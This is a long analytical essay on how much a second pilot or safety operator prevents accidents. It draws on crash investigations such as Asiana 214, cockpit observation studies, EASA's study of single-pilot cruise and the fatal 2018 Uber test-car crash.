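At 500 feet, Asiana's procedures required a stable approach. The speed had just reached the correct 137 knots, which was misleading because it was still falling. The engines were idling, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute when it needed about 700. Either sign should have led the crew to break off the landing, but nobody made the standard call at 500 feet. At about 200 feet, the pilots realised they were too low and too slow. At 90 feet, with the aircraft down to 110 knots, the monitoring pilot called "speed" and added power, but it was too late to climb away. The aircraft hit a seawall in front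 of the runway, and three of its 291 passengers died.

The observer had warned the pilots earlier. Plane & Pilot's *Asiana Flight 214* reports that he told investigators he called out "sink rate" several times when the aircraft was at about 1,000 feet and descending at more than 1,000 feet a minute. The instructor said he had heard the warning, but they were still too high. His answer made some sense, since an aircraft above its path has to descend faster than usual to get back to it. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, places a "sink rate" call in the final moments of the flight, when the crew could do little about it.

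The third pilot noticed a problem and the others heard his warning, but they continued the approach. The warning was at best incomplete, because it mentioned only the high rate of descent, a symptom the others could explain. The instructor would have found it much harder to dismiss a warning that the engines were idling and nothing was holding the speed, but the third pilot hadn't noticed the mode change either.

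The pilot flying expected the autothrottle to control the speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot says landing was ‘very stressful’ before crash*. He was relying on a machine for that, but he also told investigators that he didn't immediately break off the landing because he felt that only the instructor could make that decision. This is the clearest evidence from the four cockpits that one pilot left something to another, though it concerned the decision to act on a problem he had already seen. The plane lost about half of its remaining height during the delay, before anybody tried to climb.

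The NTSB attributed the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation, all of which could affect several pilots at once. It also criticised the instructor's supervision. Instructors have a reason to wait before intervening, because trainees learn by correcting their own mistakes. But when an approach is already going wrong, waiting leaves less time for a second pilot to help.

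### Does it matter who is flying?

These four cases were chosen because the whole crew failed, so they can't show which crews are most likely to fail. To find that out, researchers have looked for patterns in larger collections of accidents. The best-known pattern concerns how the captain and first officer divide their roles.

In 1994, the NTSB published a study of 37 major US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which crew errors had played a part. The captain was flying in more than 80 per cent of them. Becker (2024) examined serious events from 2000 to 2020 in a doctoral thesis, *Flight crew teamwork and decision-making*, and found that the pattern had persisted. In most of these events, the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring.

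One explanation is deference, since a first officer who is monitoring has to challenge a superior. Becker's surveys of pilots indicate that rank still makes it harder to speak up, despite decades of teamwork training, and that pilots of either rank are reluctant to take control from a colleague.

But the accident figures alone don't establish it, because captains may simply do more of the flying. Suppose the captain was flying in exactly 80 per cent of accidents. If captains also fly 80 per cent of ordinary flights, there is nothing to explain. If they fly half, the accident rate is four times as high when the captain flies as when the first officer does:

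(0.80 / 0.50) ÷ (0.20 / 0.50) = 4

If captains fly 70 per cent, the ratio is only about 1.7. Becker's abstract reports that captains were flying in the majority of events, but it doesn't give their usual share of the flying. The 80 per cent from 1994 also needs to be compared with that share. Pilots commonly take turns flying, as the Batik crew did on their two flights, so a share near half is plausible for many airlines. The comparison should cover the same airlines and years as the events, and preferably the same phase of flight, since an approach in fog is riskier than an hour of cruise.

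Even a good baseline would not account for the possibility that captains choose to fly the more demanding approaches themselves, which would produce more accidents whoever was at the controls. Captains may also take over in an emergency. Becker found that most of the events involved an airworthy aircraft and no emergency, so emergency takeovers matter less. But those events could still include difficult landings in bad weather, which can count as normal operation.

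Becker also judged, knowing how each flight ended, that the pilots could have prevented nearly all of the events. In hindsight, the Turkish crew clearly should have watched their speed for those 24 seconds, but it is hard to know how many other crews had looked away for as long without consequences.

The captain was flying on only one of the four flights above, Northwest 188. On the two flights that crashed, the senior pilot was monitoring and instructing the pilot who was flying, so a first officer's reluctance to challenge a captain who is flying can't be the main reason those crews noticed their speed so late. Instructing may have mattered more, because it gave the monitoring pilot a second task and a reason to let the other pilot continue.

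### The crews that recovered

These flights show that two or three trained pilots can fail together, but not how often they do, because investigators mostly see the crews that failed.

Accident files alone can't show how well second pilots catch what first pilots miss. Suppose the first pilot misses 1,000 dangerous problems, and each becomes an accident unless the second pilot catches it. An excellent second pilot catches 990, leaving 10 accidents, while a poor one catches 500, leaving 500. In both cases, every accident file describes two pilots who failed. Only the number of accidents differs, and interpreting it requires knowing about the problems that crews caught.

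Investigators occasionally learn of failures that crews handled safely. After the Amsterdam crash, the Dutch Safety Board learned of six similar altimeter failures in which the crews switched off the autothrottle and landed safely. Two had happened on the accident aircraft in the two days before it crashed. Those two crews hadn't reported them, because the fault didn't recur on their return flights and nobody could reproduce it on the ground. The Board found these two failures only by examining the wrecked aircraft's flight recorder. At other airlines, flight data contained several times as many false altimeter readings as pilots had reported.

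One crash among seven known flights does not mean a failure rate of one in seven, because an unknown number of other crews met the same fault and landed. The seven also differed in how hard the fault was to spot. In the four incidents after the crash, the aircraft were already on the normal descent path and flying a stable approach, so idling engines would have looked out of place sooner than on flight 1951. A safe landing also does not show that the second pilot caught the problem, because the pilot flying may have noticed the falling speed first.

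Similarly, the Northwest controllers said that when an aircraft went silent, they would ask its airline to send a message, and the pilots would normally come back on the radio. This experience made the controllers slow to worry about flight 188, but it also suggests that most crews who lose contact notice an alert like the one these two pilots missed.

When a crew recovers, its lapse may go unreported, even if it came close to disaster. On Batik's flight to Kendari, a tired captain watched alone while the first officer slept, and they landed without trouble. KNKT learned of this only because it was investigating the return flight. When the captain woke on the return flight and finally answered the radio, he told controllers that the aircraft had had a communication problem that was now resolved.

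## What does a second pilot add on ordinary flights, and what is lost without one?

Observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights can see the lapses that crews correct and never report. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes 60 such observed flights on two US airlines and one foreign airline. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew and noted every deviation he could see from the airline's written procedures, however small. He counted 899, an average of 15 per flight.

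The pilots made 314 of these deviations in operating the aircraft, such as leaving a system switched off or setting the autopilot wrongly. The other 585 were lapses in the safeguards that should catch such slips: 194 in using checklists and 391 in monitoring.

Somebody corrected 161 of the 899 deviations, or 18 per cent. The pilot responsible for the deviation made 17 per cent of these corrections, and the other pilot made 63 per cent. Air traffic controllers, Berman and a few others made the rest. The other pilot therefore corrected about one in nine of all the deviations.

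That sounds alarmingly low, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of deviation.

| Deviation | Number seen | Corrected by anyone | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong setting on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| Lapse in communication with air traffic control | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Aircraft system set wrongly | 62 | 32 | 52% |
| Error in using the flight computer | 40 | 16 | 40% |
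| Not monitoring the aircraft's state or position | 67 | 9 | 13% |
| Required callout late or missing | 211 | 12 | 6% |
| Required verification skipped | 113 | 1 | 1% |
| All deviations, including kinds not listed | 899 | 161 | 18% |

Crews corrected about half of the wrong settings of the autopilot, flight computer and other systems. A wrong setting stays on a display or a switch, where either pilot can find it later. When a pilot skips a verification, there is nothing to find afterward, and the unverified item was usually right anyway.

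Of the 211 late or missing callouts, 137 were the call the monitoring pilot should make when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from the altitude where it will level off. A chime also sounds at that point, and the pilots often waited for it. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews missed this call about a third of the time, and they suspect automation complacency because the chime is so reliable. But the chime may not sound if the pilots have set the autopilot wrongly and it isn't preparing to level off, which is when the call would be most useful.

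First officers sometimes caught the captain's mistakes. On one take-off, the captain forgot to engage the autothrottle, and the first officer noticed and switched it on as the aircraft accelerated. Another captain turned on the engine anti-ice before entering cloud but not the ignition that should go with it, and the first officer noticed just as they reached the cloud. A third captain, approaching the gate, called for an engine to be shut down, and the first officer pointed out that the auxiliary power unit, which would normally take over, wasn't working.

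### Why most uncaught deviations do no harm

Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of each deviation on 31 of the flights. Of the 518 deviations, 460 had no visible effect except to weaken a safeguard. For example, when a pilot forgot the 1,000-foot call, the autopilot still levelled off correctly. Another 12 deviations led to further errors, and 44 put the aircraft into a state that the crew had to notice and correct, such as a wrong speed or too little fuel in reserve. In one case the aircraft was too close to terrain.

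A slip that is harmless on most flights can still be fatal. The most common of these undesired states was a wrongly set system, and one such setting led to the crash of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 in 2005. The pressurisation switch was in the manual position, apparently because maintenance staff had left it there. The two pilots missed it when they prepared the cockpit, and again on two checklists. They then misread the warning that followed and kept climbing until they passed out from lack of oxygen. All 121 people on board died. The same two people had made all three checks, each time expecting the switch to be set correctly.

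Berman's flights also give some idea of how common the lapses described in accident reports are on ordinary flights. Airlines require an approach to be stable by a certain height, with the speed, descent rate, engine power and flaps all within limits. Eleven of the 60 approaches were unstable at some point. Two crews corrected this by the final height at which their airline required a stable approach, and one crew broke off the landing. The other eight continued against the rules, and monitoring pilots left out calls they should have made. All eight aircraft were stable before touchdown, though one became stable only at 200 feet.

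The crew of Asiana 214 also left out a required call and continued an unstable approach. If crews often do the same and land safely, the missing call alone can't explain the crash, though omitting it removed a chance to prevent the crash.

### How far the detection figures can be trusted

Airlines collect similar data in line operations safety audits, in which trained observers ride with crews who have agreed to take part. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) summarises more than 4,500 of these flights at 25 airlines. Observers saw at least one error on about 80 per cent of flights, and an average of about three per flight. Crews failed to detect or respond to roughly 45 per cent of the errors. About a quarter of all errors led to another error or to an undesired aircraft state.

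Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002), in *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety*, report a worse figure from an earlier set of more than 2,000 flights, in which crews missed 64 per cent of unintentional errors. But Dismukes and Berman cite a simulator study in which crews detected and dealt with 63 per cent of errors.

These rates differ largely because the researchers counted different things. Berman recorded five times as many deviations per flight as the audits recorded errors, and most of the additional ones were presumably trivial. A pilot who notices a trivial slip may reasonably ignore it. In simulator research that Dismukes and Berman describe, pilots who hadn't challenged a colleague's error most often said they had noticed it but thought it too minor to mention. The next most common reason was that they hadn't noticed it. An observer in the cockpit usually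 can't tell whether a pilot who says nothing has missed the error or chosen to ignore it.

Crews may also be more careful when somebody is watching, which would make the observers' figures too favourable. Merritt and Klinect write that pilots who fear consequences revert to their best "angel performance", which is why the audits promise confidentiality. But observed pilots evidently don't hide everything. Berman saw 17 checklists performed from memory, which is against the rules, and an early audit classed 54 per cent of errors as intentional non-compliance. A first officer might also hesitate to correct the captain in front of a stranger, which would make the second pilot look less useful than usual.

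A single observer has other limits. Berman could see which way a pilot's head was turned but not what the pilot was looking at, and he was sometimes writing when the crew was busiest. He also had to speak up about serious safety problems, and he corrected 11 deviations himself.

More importantly, he had no lone pilots to compare with these crews. A second pilot can prevent slips as well as catch them. When one pilot handles the radio and the other therefore makes no error in flying, there is no deviation to count. Having a colleague may also make each pilot less careful, as it did for the students in Berlin. The observations show that crews leave many slips uncorrected, but not how many more would go uncorrected with one pilot.

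### Captains catch more than first officers

Captains corrected 27.9 per cent of the deviations first officers made while flying, but first officers corrected only 12.1 per cent of those captains made. Dismukes and Berman couldn't determine whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or kept quiet about more of them. In the simulator research they cite, captains tended to give commands while first officers tended to hint, and first officers were less willing to challenge an error if doing so would embarrass the captain.

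This difference may help explain why captains were flying in more than 80 per cent of the accidents that the NTSB studied in 1994. That figure needs a baseline, and Berman's flights supply a rough one, because the captain was flying on 37 of the 60, or 62 per cent. If that share also held for the earlier period, the accident rate would be about 2.5 times as high with the captain flying as with the first officer flying:

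(0.80 / 0.62) ÷ (0.20 / 0.38) ≈ 2.5

The baseline comes from different airlines some two decades later, and some captains may have chosen to fly because an observer was on board.

First officers' weaker monitoring would explain only part of such a gap. They left 88 per cent of captains' deviations uncorrected, while captains left 72 per cent of first officers' deviations uncorrected, so a captain's deviation was about a fifth more likely to go uncorrected. The difference would have to be much larger for dangerous errors than for trivial ones to produce 2.5 times as many accidents.

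When flying, both captains and first officers caught fewer than one in ten of the monitoring pilot's deviations. Dismukes and Berman suggest that the flying pilots may have been too busy to notice the deviations or may have given catching them low priority.

Pilots also seem to work better together after their first day as a pair. Crews on that first day made 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for other crews. Large airlines routinely pair pilots who have never met, so two pilots may protect each other less on their first day together than a few days later.

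### One pilot awake in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly alone during long stretches of cruise while the other sleeps. They argue that today's automation makes this possible and that long flights would then need fewer pilots. European researchers led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre examined the idea for EASA and described the result in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025).

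Researchers worked through scenarios ranging from a routine change of heading to a fire. For each, they set out what two pilots do now, removed one pilot, and asked whether equipment or a procedure could do that pilot's work. For example, if the aircraft strays from its target speed, the autopilot may have disconnected, failed or been given a wrong setting. A lone pilot has to find out which and respond at once, with nobody to check the diagnosis. The researchers concluded that, to be as safe as two pilots in this case, a lone pilot would need a system or procedure to help choose the right action and check it.

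The researchers also interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two experiments in airliner simulators. They did not estimate how many accidents the change would cause, and they could not have done so with much confidence because the manufacturers had not given them details of the equipment meant to replace the second pilot.

Airline crews already fly with only one alert pilot at times. European guidance allows controlled rest of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery before the rested pilot takes control. Under the proposals, one pilot would fly alone for periods of two to two and a half hours. These periods would be longer than current rest breaks, and the second pilot's absence would be a planned part of the flight rather than an occasional remedy for tiredness.

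### Losing the cross-check

The missing cross-check is the only one of the study's main concerns that involves a healthy, alert pilot making a mistake. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, describes how airlines teach crews to do this check. The pilot says what they intend to do before acting, a colleague verifies that it is right, and both then monitor the result. A pilot alone can only go over their own reasoning again, and is likely to repeat the mistake in it.

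In an experiment in an Airbus A350 simulator, a pilot flying alone had to deal with a medical emergency in the cabin and at first chose the wrong airport to divert to. When the resting pilot returned, the two worked through the decision together and corrected it. Rutten and colleagues take this as a sign of how vulnerable decisions are when one person makes them. The case shows how a second pilot can help, but one error does not establish how often lone pilots make such mistakes, and two pilots can also choose the wrong airport.

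In the same experiment, a complicated system failure gave some lone pilots a high workload, though this varied a lot between crews. Pilots who foresaw trouble in the medical emergency and woke their colleague early had less to do than those who waited. So a lone pilot also needs to judge when the work is about to become too much for one person.

Computers could check some predictable tasks, such as whether an altitude matches the clearance. The researchers thought current technology could not check every decision pilots make. They also singled out failures that trigger no warning, such as false position readings caused by counterfeit GPS signals. Noticing these failures depends on a pilot's training, experience and alertness. A second pilot would add another chance to notice them, although both pilots would see the same false position.

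### When the lone pilot can't fly

The study's other concerns are whether the pilot at the controls can still function and how soon the sleeping pilot can take over. Both would remain even if a computer could check every decision perfectly.

Tiredness is the most ordinary problem that a second pilot helps with. In an experiment in an A320 simulator, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot, although the workload was comfortable. The pilots flying alone said they were bored throughout, and several believed they had briefly dozed off. The trial was small, but its result is unsurprising, because people who keep watch with little to do tend to become drowsy. A colleague who is awake can talk, share the watch and notice when the other pilot is getting sleepy. On the Batik Air flight, one pilot was already asleep, so nobody noticed when the other dozed off too.

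Sudden illness is much rarer, and the published rates are hard to reconcile. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a companion report on flights with only one pilot on board, quotes a rate of 0.45 medical incapacitations per 10 million flight hours. That is probably too low, because the same report mentions 51 incapacitations on scheduled US airline flights in the 1980s. At the quoted rate, 51 incapacitations would have taken more than a billion flight hours, several times what US airlines flew in that decade. The final report on cruise flight puts the rate of sudden and complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million, presumably per flight hour.

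Partial incapacitation seems to be far more common. In a survey of European pilots, the 4,161 respondents who gave information about incapacitation or impairment had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours on average. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would see a case every seven or eight months. The survey didn't define the term, and the answers apparently include severe tiredness. Pilots with something to report may also have been more likely to answer. Still, the true rate could be higher, because the survey includes only cases that a colleague noticed.

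When one pilot suddenly falls ill, the second is close to the independent backup that the simple reliability calculation assumes, because one pilot's heart attack does not make the other's more likely. Suppose each pilot becomes incapacitated once per million flight hours, and the other takes over safely 99 times in 100. A two-pilot crew would then have an incapacitation every 500,000 hours, but would lose an aircraft this way only once in 50 million hours. A lone pilot with no automatic rescue would lose one every million hours. Tiredness, food poisoning or a loss of cabin pressure, however, can disable both pilots.

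Accident records from the 1980s show the same contrast. In all 51 airline incapacitations, the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. For charter and similar flights, the accident data include 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, and all the deaths were on single-pilot flights. These numbers don't give a lone pilot's chance of surviving an incapacitation, because one who felt ill but managed to land might never appear in accident data, while airlines may record an incapacitation even when the flight ends normally. But most of the difference is probably due to the airliners having someone else on board who could fly them.

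A pilot sleeping elsewhere on the aircraft can also take over, but something must first alert them. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. The European researchers want any replacement for the second pilot to do as well, but they found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Cameras that track the eyes may fail in bad light or when the pilot wears sunglasses. Monitoring for odd control inputs helps little in cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for a long time. The system could prompt the pilot to press a button now and then, as systems on some trains do, but this could interrupt other work and cause false alarms.

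Cabin crew could check on a lone pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment, the next check would come seven and a half minutes later on average, five times as long as a colleague took in the simulator study. A flight attendant might also miss subtle confusion that another pilot would recognise, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

### Waking the other pilot

People think and react poorly just after waking. This sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, according to research reviewed by Rutten and colleagues. A rule could bar the woken pilot from flying or taking part in decisions until it passes, but most participants in the A350 experiment found such a rule hard to follow. Several called a fixed waiting time unrealistic, especially if the captain was the one waking up. In an emergency, the lone pilot would have to choose between doing everything alone and accepting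 help from someone who wasn't fully alert.

The A320 experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on crew performance. Crews also handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. However, the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test how well a pilot would handle a fire alone. Crews did report difficulty working as a team again, partly because one pilot had missed so much of the flight.

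Loss of cabin pressure leaves the least time to respond. At 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness after a rapid loss of pressure. The researchers doubted that a sleeping pilot could wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

The remaining obstacle is lavatory breaks. The lone pilot would have to stay strapped in, in case of turbulence, and could not leave the seat. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between lavatory visits on average, about as long as the proposed periods of flying alone. A pilot who can't wait is effectively incapacitated, and the colleague who takes over may have just woken up.

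Because of these gaps, EASA concluded that equal safety could not be sufficiently demonstrated, but it did not find that having one pilot leads to more accidents. Most of the evidence is also specific to this proposal. For instance, evidence on sleep inertia doesn't show how much an alert second pilot improves monitoring.

### Jets that one pilot already flies

Comparing small aircraft flown by one pilot with those flown by two doesn't directly test what the second pilot adds, because the aircraft differ too. Regulators have certified several light jets for a single pilot, including the Cessna Citation 525, the Pilatus PC-24 and the HondaJet, and these are designed so that one person can manage the work. According to Rutten and colleagues, the approval depends on the cockpit's equipment and layout. For example, the HondaJet may fly with one pilot only if its autopilot works.

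In September 2026, the FAA decided to end exemptions that had allowed one pilot to fly certain other Cessna Citations. The exempted jets had roughly twice the accident rate of a comparison group. But the aircraft in both groups had only one pilot, so the comparison can't show how many accidents a second pilot would have prevented. The difference may come from how demanding the exempted jets are to fly, their age, their pilots' experience or the kinds of trips they made. The decision may well be right anyway, since a second pilot should help most when one person has too much to do.

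Comparing one-pilot and two-pilot flights in business aviation would come closer to showing what a second pilot adds, but the flights may differ in other ways too. Company flight departments with professional crews may train more often and use better-equipped aircraft than owners who fly themselves. They would then probably have fewer accidents even if each of their pilots flew alone. The comparison can also understate the benefit of a second pilot if operators add one mainly for long nights, bad weather or difficult airports.

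Suppose pilots flying alone have one accident in 10,000 easy trips, and two-person crews have one in 10,000 hard trips. If lone pilots would have had three accidents on the hard trips, the second pilot prevented two of them, but the equal accident rates don't show this. A useful study would compare single-pilot and two-pilot flights in the same model of jet, on similar trips, with pilots of similar experience, and would count flights or hours as well as accidents. It would need a great many flights, because accidents are rare even with one pilot.

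The requirement for two pilots in large airliners rests partly on how many people a crash would kill, as well as on accident rates. Rutten and colleagues note that regulators accept one pilot in small aircraft partly because fewer people would die in a crash. A large airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers. If a second pilot prevented accidents equally often in small aircraft and large airliners, the one in the airliner would save far more lives and cost much less per passenger.

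### The argument over smaller crews

Supporters of smaller crews can point out that airliners once carried navigators and flight engineers as well as pilots. Shively and colleagues attribute the loss of both jobs to computers, and the loss of the flight engineer to more reliable aircraft as well. They propose treating advanced automation as a crew member that exchanges information with the pilot and backs the pilot up. Supporters also argue that pilots already fly alone whenever a colleague naps or goes to the lavatory. Planned rest could give pilots more opportunity to sleep, though Rutten and colleagues could not say whether pilots would end up better rested.

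Removing the navigator and flight engineer is a limited precedent for removing the second pilot, because the two remaining pilots could still check each other and take over from each other. Going from two pilots to one removes both protections, so the automation would have to provide them as well as do the second pilot's tasks.

Pilots' unions argue that nothing yet replaces the second pilot. They have an interest in keeping jobs, but IFALPA's list of dangers comes from the European regulator's own assessment. The case for two pilots is weaker if it suggests that they already monitor reliably. Sumwalt, who chaired a human-factors group at the Air Line Pilots Association, co-wrote the paper reporting that crews missed 64 per cent of unintentional errors. He and his colleagues concluded that airlines should train pilots to monitor better. A manufacturer could use the same figure to argue that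 the human cross-check is not such a high standard to match.

Both can be right, because a computer that caught half of all wrong settings might match the second pilot at that task, judging by the flights Berman studied, but still be unable to land the aircraft if the first pilot collapsed. It could also be an excellent addition to a two-person crew.

It is unclear whether flying without a second pilot would save money. In the European study, researchers assumed that regulators would keep the present limits on pilots' duty hours, and on that basis they expected no economic benefit. Airlines would have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training. Longer duty periods might bring savings, but the researchers found no sign that regulators would allow them.

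By late 2026, the FAA had moved towards requiring more second pilots, at least in the Citations. EASA has kept open the idea of smaller crews in the longer term, but it wants manufacturers to prove the new technology on flights with two pilots first, including systems that monitor a pilot's alertness and reduce the workload. These flights would let researchers compare how reliably and quickly the systems and the second pilot detect a drowsy pilot or a wrong setting, and how often each raises a false alarm. They would not show how a pilot behaves after two hours alone.

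## Would a second operator have prevented the fatal Uber test crash?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The only person in the car was Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road. She was looking down towards where she had put her phone. Until about five months earlier, a second operator would have sat beside her. That person would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, though nobody can prove this. They would probably have helped more by keeping Vasquez off her phone than by shouting a warning.

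### A car with one safeguard left

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a test route. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each change discarded the record of her earlier movement, so the software couldn't determine that she was walking into the car's path.

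The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. By then, even the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent a collision. Uber had designed the software to sound an alert and slow the car gently in that situation, rather than brake hard to soften the impact, and the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit.

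The car, a Volvo, also had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and that the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, assuming its sensors worked ideally. Its automatic braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

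This left Vasquez as the main protection in an emergency. She had driven the route in autonomous mode 73 times. Her phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and cabin video shows her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023).

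Uber could have found such habits in the cabin video, but managers rarely reviewed it unless someone had reported a possible infraction. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and no colleague had ever reported her.

### Why Uber removed the second operator

The second operator sat in the passenger seat and recorded events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber removed the second operator and gave this job to the driver. It had fitted the cars with a tablet that let an operator record an event with one or two taps, and it told the NTSB that having one operator per car let it run more cars.

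A spokeswoman told the Pittsburgh radio station WESA that Uber could make better use of its existing operators instead of "hiring on a ton more". An unnamed source cited in Route Fifty's *Uber Has Terminated Its Self-driving Car Operators In Pittsburgh* (2018) said that Uber called the change a step towards having no operators, but also admitted that it would cut costs. Fortune (2018), citing the New York Times, reported that some employees had objected on safety grounds.

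Uber maintained that it had lost no protection, because the person in the passenger seat had never been responsible for safety. Two former operators disagreed in interviews with CityLab (2018). One of them, Ryan Kelley, said that co-pilots watched the sidewalks for people about to step out, and both said that having company helped drivers stay alert. Uber had dismissed both men, which gave them reasons to be critical, but the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* partly supports them, since it lists identifying abnormal driving and calling out road signs among the co-pilot's duties. Uber also kept two operators in cars testing new hardware or software, when there was presumably more to record and more that could go wrong.

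The sole operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. According to employees cited in Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, the operator also had to identify objects when the car prompted them to. The extra work made the job harder but doesn't explain this crash. Vasquez said she had been attending to the tablet just before the impact, but the tablet's records show she hadn't touched it for the last 19 minutes.

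### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB regarded the second operator as a layer of protection that Uber had removed. That person could have noticed a hazard and acted to prevent a crash, and would have been a reminder of the driver's responsibilities. It concluded that removing the second operator increased the demands on the first and made Uber's poor oversight more harmful.

The National Transportation Safety Board did not find that a second operator would have prevented the crash. It gave the probable cause as the failure of the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to monitor the road and the car because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency. The board did not specifically list the change to one operator among them. It also found that an attentive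 operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Whether a second operator would have kept Vasquez attentive, or warned her soon enough, is a matter of judgement.

### Was there time for a warning?

A second operator would have had no pedals. Short of grabbing the wheel, they could have helped only by warning Vasquez, so one person would have had to notice the danger and the other respond to it.

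The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds and about 243 feet before the collision, just as Herzberg entered the next lane. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment.

This limit is probably too strict. The investigators seem to have subtracted the time the car needed to stop, 2.1 seconds, from the time it took to reach Herzberg without hard braking. But a braking car covers less ground each second, so what matters is the distance it needs. Police tests found that the car could slow at 0.92 g, or about 9.0 metres per second squared. At 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, its stopping distance was therefore

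19.7² ÷ (2 × 9.0) ≈ 21.5 metres, or about 70 feet

The car was still that far away a little over a second before impact. If the brakes had reached full force at once, Vasquez could have started braking as late as about 2.7 seconds after the road straightened and still stopped in time.

The table shows how quickly a spoken warning would have used up this time. The delays are illustrative, and the impact speeds are calculated from the car's recorded speed and the police braking figure.

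| Step | Quick | Middling | Slow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Second operator sees Herzberg and recognises the danger | 0.5 s | 0.9 s | 1.2 s |
| Second operator shouts one word | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 0.6 s |
| Vasquez looks up and understands | 0.6 s | 0.9 s | 1.1 s |
| Vasquez brakes fully | 0.4 s | 0.6 s | 0.7 s |
| Total | 1.8 s | 2.9 s | 3.6 s |
| Time left before the original impact | 2.1 s | 1.0 s | 0.3 s |
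| Speed on reaching Herzberg | Stops first | About 13 mph | About 34 mph |

Only the quick warning meets the NTSB's limit, by a tenth of a second. Vasquez's actual reactions were closer to the slower columns. With no warning, she began steering about a second after she looked up, and braking after about 1.7 seconds. She might have reacted faster if a shout had alerted her that something was wrong.

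Even the middling warning could well have saved Herzberg's life. It would have come too late to stop the car, but the car would have reached her at a third of its actual impact speed, with about a ninth of the energy. She would also have had about half a second longer to walk clear. Raj Rajkumar, who led research on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told CityLab soon after the crash that she might have lived if the driver had seen her even half a second earlier. Half a second of full braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 30 mph, so his claim is plausible but far from certain.

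All three columns apply only if the second operator was looking at the road when it straightened. If that person was finishing a note and looked up one second later, the middling warning would come too late for any braking before the impact, and the quick one would only just be in time. The laptop might not have been much of a distraction, though, because Vasquez had recorded no event for 19 minutes and a colleague may have had nothing to type. But she was watching a show for much of that time and may have missed things that a dedicated recorder would have noted.

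A passenger might also have seen Herzberg sooner. The NTSB started counting at the end of the bend because drivers usually watch their own lane while following a curve, but nothing blocked the view from the car during the last 5.6 seconds. Someone who wasn't steering could have looked across the bend and seen her up to 1.7 seconds earlier. With that much extra time, Vasquez would have been able to stop after the middling warning.

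However, a second operator who saw the pedestrian would also have had to realise that the car wouldn't slow down for her. Operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and shouting every time would soon have become a nuisance, so the natural thing was to wait and see whether the car or the driver reacted. A car braking gently (at 0.3 g) from 45 mph needs about 225 feet to stop, so to stop gently for Herzberg, the car would have had to start braking almost as soon as the road straightened. A watchful second operator could have noticed that it hadn't. But waiting another half-second to be sure would have raised the impact speed in the middling case from about 13 mph to about 30.

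### Would company have kept her off the phone?

A second operator would not have needed to react within seconds if their presence had discouraged Vasquez from watching the show. Her phone was at the bottom of the centre console, out of the camera's view but probably easy to see from the passenger seat. Uber's rules allowed it to dismiss operators for using a phone while operating a test car, and the company encouraged operators to report one another. Few people would stream a show for 40 minutes beside a colleague who might report them. This could have worked even if the colleague had spent most of the trip looking at a laptop, because Vasquez would have known that they might glance across at any time.

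The NTSB estimated that Vasquez would have had two to four seconds to respond if she had been watching the road. This estimate is the best reason to think a second operator would have changed the outcome.

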